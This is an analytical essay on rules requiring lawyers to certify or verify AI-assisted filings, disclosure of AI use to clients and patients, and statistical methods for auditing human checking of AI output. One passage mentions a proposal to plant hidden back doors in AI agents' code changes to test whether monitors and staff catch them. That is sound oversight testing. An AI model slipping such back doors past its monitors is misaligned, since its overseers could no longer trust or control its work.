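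An accuracy rule adds almost no paperwork, because people already have to sign. Part of its burden falls on careful people, such as the signer in *Gharavi v. Google*, who relied on Bloomberg Law and whom the court excused. A Florida judge could also excuse such a person from sanctions, but would first have to find that the representation was false. The court also does not learn which tool produced an error unless it asks afterwards.

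### Two appeals courts with opposite answers

The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it, as Elrod recounts in *Fletcher*. After *Mata*, a subcommittee of three judges drafted a rule that would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Elrod dates the subcommittee to spring 2024, but the notice of the proposed rule that she cites is dated 4 January 2024, so the work probably began earlier.

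The court received thirteen comments from judges, professors and practising lawyers. Many argued that the rule was unnecessary because Rule 11 and the rules for federal appeals already required lawyers to file accurate documents. The subcommittee recommended dropping the proposal. The court agreed, and posted a notice on its website reminding lawyers to review their filings.

In February 2026, Elrod still considered the existing rules "well equipped" for such cases, though she wrote that the problem was getting worse. Her examples were eleven cases from lower courts in her circuit in which lawyers had filed hallucinated material, ten of them decided in July 2025 or later. Nobody knows how many of those lawyers would have signed a certificate without checking anything, so the cases don't prove that the court made a mistake.

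The existing duties seem sufficient to punish lawyers, and Heather Hersh was punished under them in that case. Whether they are enough to make lawyers check AI-generated text is a separate question, and the comments Elrod describes were mostly about what lawyers already had to do. A certificate would at least have made Hersh's explanation easier to test. When she filed the brief, three months before the court questioned her, she would have had to state whether she had used AI and whether a human had checked its text. If she had claimed that someone had checked it, the sixteen false quotations would have been strong evidence against that claim.

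The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, treated the same existing duties as a reason to add a rule. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings they had not checked. The court published a proposal in September and took comments until 18 October.

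The 10th Circuit adopted its human fact-check rule on 20 November, becoming the first federal appeals court to do so. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that filers who use AI will have to certify that a human verified every cited authority and quotation. From January 2027, the court can punish a violation with a fine or an order to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. It can also strike the document, treat the affected argument as abandoned or dismiss the appeal. Those last penalties fall on the client, who probably had no part in checking the brief.

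### The position in late 2026

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national organisation for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which gives advice on professional ethics and doesn't bind courts. Under the opinion, lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what it can and can't do, and how much they must independently check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who says "I didn't know it could invent cases" is therefore closer to admitting incompetence than to offering an excuse. Lawyers don't have to tell clients about every use of AI, but they must if the client asks or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

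Florida's accuracy rule took effect on 15 June 2026. In *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the state supreme court called earlier local orders on AI reasonable but complained of a "patchwork" of different obligations, and barred lower courts from requiring their own disclosures or certificates. Lower courts may still warn people about AI and control how their own staff use it. In February, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) had issued an order on AI in filings, which it withdrew on 1 June in *2026 Admin Order 26-24*.

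The Texas Supreme Court took comments on its proposed rule until 1 September and expected the rule to apply from 1 October. Demir still describes it as a proposal in a paper that includes figures from 19 October. A parallel rule for appeals would also cover invented citations to the case record.

California is addressing AI use through its ethics rules instead of its court forms. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add official comments explaining lawyers' existing duties. Before submitting a document to a court, a lawyer would have to verify that no authority in it is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The draft text, in *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), would also require lawyers to verify the authorities they cite to clients and other parties. Consultation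 on the current version closed on 6 August.

The California proposal would also require managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and lawyers to instruct their non-lawyer staff in using it. These supervisory duties address the excuse "my paralegal wrote it" better than a certificate from the signer does, because a lawyer who gave no instructions would have to explain that omission too.

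Other courts require litigants to check AI output. The Eastern District of Texas has applied this duty to all litigants since December 2025, after previously imposing it only on people without lawyers, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar rule in June 2026 that covers evidence as well as citations, with sanctions that could end a case, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports.

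The federal courts have been less strict with their own staff. Their administrative office issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their error-filled rulings. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes the office as saying that the guidance allows "use of and experimentation with AI tools" and suggests that users, who include judges' clerks, consider whether to disclose it. Lawyers in the Northern District of Texas, by contrast, must disclose AI use on the first page of a filing.

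### The price of admitting AI use

People who disclose AI use may lose others' trust even if their work is good. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in thirteen experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others, as well as organisations such as investment funds. In each experiment, they had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. Schilke and Reimann attribute the difference to a feeling that using AI for such work isn't quite legitimate.

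People who liked technology lost less trust, but they still lost some. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a professional can't avoid the loss by saying that the rules require disclosure. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

A professional could weigh these two losses and decide to say nothing. Suppose a consultant loses 10 points of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 25 by being exposed. A consultant who cares only about trust does better on average by hiding it whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. A weakly enforced disclosure rule makes this worse, because people who obey it lose trust that those who ignore it usually keep. An accuracy rule creates no incentive to hide AI use, since everybody signs the same statement.

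The experiments can't show how a judge would react to a disclosure in a brief. Judges read the arguments and the other side's reply as well as the disclosure. The effect may also change as AI use becomes ordinary. It would be useful to repeat some of Schilke and Reimann's experiments with judges or paying clients.

Schwartz, Hersh and Deloitte all understated their use of AI when they first admitted it, which suggests that professionals expect a penalty for disclosing it. But by then all three were also trying to limit the consequences of an error.

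### Telling patients beforehand

Hospitals also have to decide whether to tell patients in advance that their care will involve AI. Clinicians and patients disagree about this, both with each other and among themselves.

*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Patient advocates and ethicists generally wanted patients to know when AI helps with a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a message to the patient. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own workload. One physician expected to spend most of each appointment explaining the software.

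A bioinformatician in the group compared using AI to choosing stitches, which surgeons do without asking the patient's permission. Another participant pointed out that clinicians can't turn some of the models off, so it was unclear whether a patient who objected could be treated. Some suggested telling patients about AI without letting them opt out. Only two patient advocates took part, so the study is better evidence of the arguments than of how many people hold each view.

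A Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. The review requirement matters because telling a patient about the software doesn't make anyone check its output. Participants in the same study trusted OpenEvidence, an AI tool that summarises medical research, because it cites its sources and, they believed, doesn't hallucinate. A doctor who believes that could tell every patient about the tool and still not look up the sources.

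Patients in Belgium were less insistent on disclosure than the Texan advocates. Some of those interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* thought using AI was the doctor's own business. Another wanted to be told that the opinion was the doctor's but that AI had influenced it. Some doctors thought disclosure respected patients' right to decide, while others feared it would cause confusion, or anxiety about false alarms that a doctor would have dismissed.

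Junior doctors were more enthusiastic in *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, where 89% thought clinicians should disclose AI use to patients. But only 30 replied, and they were answering a general question. The Belgian and Texan doctors had been asked to think about particular tools and conversations, which is when practical objections come up.

Telling patients in advance that AI will be used helps them ask about its role if something later goes wrong. Of the 51 patients who completed the Belgian survey, 12 did not know whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis. Patients who don't know this can't ask what the software found or whether a doctor looked independently. A hospital could tell them in a short notice, "Software will mark possible problems on your scan, and a radiologist will read the whole scan as well." The hospital would then find it hard to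 leave either the software or the radiologist out of a later explanation.

### Does certification reduce false citations?

No published study appears to measure whether certificates reduce false citations. Counts of court cases are a poor substitute. Henderson reports that, according to Charlotin, cases of hallucinated citations have decreased worldwide this year because of greater awareness and better models. Yet by October more than half of the cases in Charlotin's database were from 2026. He may have meant that the monthly rate had begun to fall, but the yearly totals can't show that.

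The counts also vary by source. In early June, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, compared with 889 cases flagged for suspect citations on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its competitor Westlaw. A new rule could raise the count while errors fall, because judges who have just adopted it may look harder for violations. If better models are already reducing errors, cases in the Tenth Circuit might fall in 2027 even if the certificate has no effect.

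Existing rules allow some rough comparisons. Researchers could use the same kind of before-and-after samples as for Oregon's fines to compare the Northern District of Texas, which requires disclosure, with the Eastern District, which extended its checking rule to lawyers in December 2025. The people checking the citations should not know which court each brief came from. Lawyers who practise in both districts would make any difference between the districts harder to detect, since they may check all their briefs the same way.

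Florida allows a comparison over a shorter period. In the spring of 2026, some of its circuits had local AI orders and others didn't. Since June, they have all had the same rule. If the local orders worked, the circuits that had them should have seen fewer false citations than the others in the spring, and the gap should have narrowed after June. A few months of filings may be too little to detect this, and the courts with the worst problems may have been the most likely to issue orders, which would skew the comparison.

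A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. A court's electronic filing system could require half of the lawyers to sign a certificate at each upload, while the other half file as before. The court should randomly assign each lawyer to one group rather than assigning each filing separately, because a lawyer who has seen the certificate may check later briefs more carefully even without it. Researchers would then check the citations in both groups' briefs, including briefs that nobody had challenged.

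If 2% of briefs contain a false citation and the certificate halves that rate, the trial would need about 2,300 briefs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many briefs come from the same lawyers. Software could look up most of the citations, and people could read the doubtful ones. The researchers should count invented cases separately from false quotations and misdescribed holdings, because a lawyer can honestly certify that every case exists after a quick search that wouldn't reveal the other two errors.

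## Designing an audit of human checking

An organisation can believe that it has a human check when it doesn't. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO concluded that many were probably letting software make recruitment decisions without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it. If asked whether a person reviewed each decision, many of those employers would probably have given the wrong answer. An audit therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about their own checking.

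### Verification records

The easiest evidence to collect is a verification record that people make as they work. A useful record has an entry for every citation or factual claim, giving the checker's name, the time, the source they opened, the passage they relied on and any correction they made. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes measures for AI companies, suggests also recording how much AI helped with the review and whether each defect was found during the review, after it, or only once the output was in use. Both fields would suit any office. If an office finds 40 errors in a year and only 30 of them during review, it knows that at least 10 got past its checkers.

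Confirming that a source exists is only part of checking it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal source must also support the claim, apply in the right jurisdiction, be current, and have the legal status that the writer gives it. In their example, someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The 30-day rule for civil appeals is real, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker who wrote "rule exists, 30 days" would have confirmed a wrong answer. They devised these criteria for evaluating legal AI systems, but the criteria would also work as columns in a checker's record.

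The checker should fill in each entry while the source is still open. Software can add the time automatically, which makes backdating harder.

Verification records easily turn into box-ticking. An associate who marks forty citations "verified" in three minutes can't have read them. It helps to make checkers copy out the supporting passage and its page number, because finding these normally requires opening the source. But a chatbot can also supply a plausible passage, so the auditor should compare a few entries with the sources.

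A record with no corrections is also worth examining. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit guide, tells organisations to log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. If 2% of an AI tool's citations are false and the errors are independent, the chance that 200 citations contain no false ones is less than 2%. A checker who has passed 200 in a row may have an unusually good tool, but is more likely not checking them.

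*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect errors. One item on its sample checklist is whether staff have had adequate training in the AI system's limits. Deloitte could have marked that item as met for the team that missed the false references.

### How many citations to check

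Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them false, and a partner checks ten at random. The chance that the partner misses the first false citation is 30/40, and if so, the chance of missing the second is 29/39. The chance of missing both is therefore (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%. The partner has about a 44% chance of catching at least one and about a 6% chance of catching both.

A clean spot check is therefore weak evidence that a brief is sound. The partner would have to check 27 citations to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two, and checking the other 13 would not be much extra work. An office should check every citation in a document before anyone relies on it.

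Random samples are better for measuring how well the office checks over a longer period. If an auditor draws 60 citations from everything a firm filed last year and finds no false ones, the firm's error rate is probably below 5% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 citations, all accurate. The auditor should spread the sample over many briefs, because errors tend to cluster. Someone who skipped one lookup may well have skipped the rest, so a single false citation justifies checking the whole brief.

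Experienced checkers may object that they look up whatever seems odd instead of choosing at random. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of this idea on an AI reviewer. The reviewer checked short financial summaries, each with nine figures, at most one of which the experimenters had altered to be wrong. When it could look up only one figure, it picked the altered one about twice as often as random choice would have, but still caught only a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all. People may be better or worse at spotting suspicious items, but an invented citation often looks ordinary.

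### Planting errors

A random sample shows how many errors reached the final document, but not how many the reviewers would catch if errors became more common. That matters when the office is about to use AI more heavily. To measure this, the auditor can run a seeded-error test by placing known mistakes in the material under review and counting how many the reviewers find.

Say an auditor plants 20 errors in a batch of AI-drafted briefs and gives the briefs to the firm's usual reviewers. The reviewers catch 13 of the 20, or 65%. They also report 26 errors that nobody planted. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, those 26 are 65% of the real errors, so the batch contained about 40 and the reviewers missed about 14.

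The estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. A 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 43% to 82%. At 82% the reviewers would have missed about six real errors, and at 43% about 34.

The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- The planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the real ones are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them, there were 65 and the reviewers missed 39.
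- All 26 of the reported errors really are errors. Somebody has to confirm this.
- Reviewers work as they normally do. If they know it is a test they will probably try harder, and the result will be a best case.
- Finding one planted error doesn't lead them to the others, as it might if the auditor put five in the same brief.

The assumption about difficulty is the least safe. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that all of them missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The legal equivalent would be a brief that cites a case without mentioning that a higher court later overruled it. An audit that planted only invented cases would not test whether reviewers notice this kind of omission.

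Litvak did not measure false alarms, but an office should, because a reviewer who flags every citation will catch all the planted errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) includes a numerical example in which an organisation's detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6% when its reviewers accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, although they have become no more skilled. To measure false alarms, the auditor should include some citations that look odd but are correct.

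The auditor also needs to decide in advance what counts as catching an error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers had an hour to find 36 errors inserted into an AI-written research paper. For each problem, they recorded the location, a short summary and an explanation. This is a good format for an office too, because a vague comment like "the case law looks thin" shouldn't count as finding an invented case. All the reviewers received the same errors, but only some had an AI auditing tool, so the researchers could see whether the tool helped.

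Such tests still seem to be rare for people who oversee AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the staff. It adds that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of human reviewers.

The greatest danger of a seeded-error test is that a planted error ends up in real work. The auditor should use copies of finished documents, never a draft that is due to go out or the record of a patient under treatment. One person who isn't taking the test should keep a list of every planted error. The copies should be stored where nobody can file or send them, and the auditor should tell the reviewers it was a test as soon as they finish. Afterwards, the list-keeper can delete the copies and search the office's live files for each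 planted case name.

These precautions make the test less realistic, because a reviewer who is handed last year's brief may guess why. An office can reduce this problem by putting test copies into the ordinary review queue, provided its software blocks their release. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This tests whether they keep to their own judgment under pressure, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it safely on a real case.

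### A second reader

If two people read a document separately and each catches 65% of the errors, both will miss about 12% (0.35 × 0.35), so together they catch about 88%. This assumes that the two readers' misses are independent. But both will find the easy errors and may miss the hard ones, so their combined catch rate is probably lower than 88%.

A second reader can also make the first one less careful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for recording who oversees an AI system and how. Applying it to a hiring system with two overseers revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. If each reader relied on the other and caught only 40% of the errors, the pair would catch 64%, slightly less than one careful reader working alone.

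Separate readings also let the auditor estimate, without planting any errors, how many remain. Suppose Anna finds 26 errors and Ben finds 24, including 16 of Anna's. Ben found about 62% of Anna's errors. If he also found 62% of all the errors, there are about 39 in total. Together they found 34, so about five are left. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

The audit doesn't work if Ben sees Anna's list before he does his own check. A tick beside a citation makes him more likely to move on, much as a clean software report does, and the auditor can no longer tell what he would have found alone. Showing him the list saves time and is a sensible way to weed out false alarms, but it is best for both to save their results before comparing them. Judge Wingate's new rule that a second clerk must independently review every draft will achieve more if the chambers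 follows this procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act forbids acting on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. It does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. That is a reason to record an independent reading, but it does not show that independent readings catch more errors.

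### Copies of the sources

Wingate's other rule, that staff must attach a printout of every cited case, is the easiest defence against invented ones. However, the lawyers in *Mata* also gave the court copies of their cases, and ChatGPT had written those copies. Copies should come directly from a court or a legal database, and the file should show where the checker downloaded them. Even a genuine copy doesn't prove that anybody read the case. A copy with the relevant passage marked is better evidence, and it lets a second reader compare the claim with the source in a minute or two.

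### Automatic citation checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. Five models then looked for the errors in a test set of 390 items, with up to 30 steps each to search legal databases and the web.

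With search, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without it, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, running the model Opus 4.8. It caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained errors. The table shows the catch rates of three of the models with search, by type of error.

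| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misdescribed holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

Newer models may well do better, but some of the failures had little to do with the model. Page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases, so the models often could not check them. The test set also contained 132 correct citations that returned no match in CourtListener, the free database the models used. Gemini wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0%.

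Liu and colleagues analysed errors that GPT-5 had missed. In about 37% of them, it had used up its 30 steps before reaching the citation, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 31% came from lapses such as stopping early with citations unchecked. The excerpts typically had two citations, whereas the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000. But the checker also found more than ten slips in the original briefs that their human authors had missed, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

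False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in an ordinary office than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. By a rough calculation, if only 2% of the office's citations were wrong and Claude Code flagged sound ones as often as it did in the benchmark, about one flag in six would be correct. Staff who find that five flags in six are mistaken may start to ignore them.

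An office should also check some of the cases that the software doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food-benefit payments in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their error-reduction targets when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met them when staff also reviewed some unflagged ones. A lawyer could similarly read a few of the cases that the software passed.

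A very good checker brings a different problem, because staff who rely on it get less practice. In the main example from Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, but only 21.5% when it first breaks down. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Gan and Gan also cite an observational study of colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures done without it, down from 28.4%, though something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Still, an office that uses a citation checker should run some of its seeded-error tests with the checker switched off.

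Courts could use citation-checking software themselves. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest screening documents at or before filing, which would particularly help people without lawyers. But lawyers might then leave the checking to the court.

### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, reassure the public that an official reviews every decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong. More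 training for the official would not help if the agency should never have used the algorithm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

Policies that rely on human review have kept spreading. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current US plans for AI in government. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adds that the law can reward organizations for adding a token reviewer. Some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person may remove those rights, however little that person does.

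Defenders of oversight concede much of this. Gaube and colleagues agree that it can become symbolic and turn the overseer into a scapegoat, but think it can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately, gives the overseer the means to intervene, and judges it by whether it reduces harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly looks for what helps or hinders an overseer in the system's design, the individual and the working environment. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) is more sceptical of human judgment, and argues that an AI's unreliability does not by itself justify adding a person, because somebody still has to show that the person improves the outcome. A seeded-error test can provide some of the evidence that both Green and his critics want.

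Green's argument is stronger for tasks where the reviewer can't look up the correct answer. This is true of many government algorithms, which make predictions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a lawyer can look up a citation, so failure to check citations is more likely to be a fault in how the office works than a limit of human ability. A radiologist reviewing an AI's reading of a scan is somewhere in between.

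An audit can also legitimise a bad system if the organisation decides what counts as a pass after seeing the result. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, people can defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. Before the audit, the organisation should write down the minimum catch rate below which it would stop using the AI for that task. If the minimum is 90% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, the organisation has to improve the checking or go back to drafting by hand.

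### Cost, workload and staff privacy

At six minutes a citation, checking a brief with 40 citations takes four hours. Unless the office reduces reviewers' other work, they will check only as much as they have time for. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. Similarly, Green told the *Financial Times* that the people who oversee an email provider's algorithms "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An auditor should record each reviewer's caseload next to the test results. If the catch rate drops on the busiest days, giving reviewers fewer documents would probably help more than another training course.

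Verification records and research histories also show managers what each employee did and when. An audit of citations doesn't require screen recordings or keystroke counts, which would measure how long a case was open but not whether anyone understood it. Employers should tell staff in advance that they run seeded-error tests and why.

They should also avoid using the results to rank people. For a reviewer who catches three of five planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%, so that reviewer could be one of the worst in the office or one of the best. Reporting only the combined result protects staff and is more accurate. An employer can, however, reasonably treat inventing entries in a verification record as misconduct.

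Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department, will struggle most with such testing. A lawyer who works alone can't secretly plant errors in their own drafts, but two such lawyers could exchange one filed brief each quarter and check every citation in the other's. Since most filed briefs are public, this raises few confidentiality problems. A bar association or an insurer could also prepare sets of briefs with planted errors and lend them to many firms.

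Access to sources is harder for small firms. CourtListener is free, but it could not find about 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. A commercial search can cost up to $100. Access is easier in Canada, where a free national database, CanLII, covers courts throughout the country. A small American firm that can afford only one safeguard should save a copy of every case it cites, with the relevant passage marked, and drop any citation if it can't get a copy of the case.

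### Testing a promised remedy

After an error, a firm usually promises to change something. To test the promise, a client, court or regulator can proceed as follows:

1. Write down what record the new measure should leave, and from what date. If it would leave none, like the "discussions" in Heather Hersh's *Powell* declaration, ask the firm for a measure that would.
2. Choose the documents from a complete list, such as the court's docket, instead of letting the firm pick them. Include some that the firm filed in a hurry.
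3. Ask for the records the same day, so that nobody has time to create them, and compare their timestamps with the time of filing.
4. Look up some of the entries in the original sources.
5. Repeat this six months later, when the embarrassment has worn off.

The number of filings to sample depends on how often the firm may be skipping the measure. If it skips the measure on one filing in five, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one such filing. If it skips the measure on one in twenty, the chance is only 40%, and the auditor would need to sample about 45 filings to raise it to 90%.

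Staff may carry out a remedy faithfully without catching any more errors, so the auditor can repeat the seeded-error test with new errors of the same kinds. If reviewers caught 13 of 20 before the change and catch 17 of 20 afterwards, the improvement could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 65% to 85%, the auditor would need roughly 70 planted errors in each round. A small office could reach that number by combining several smaller tests, but it would have to start testing before introducing the remedy to have a baseline.
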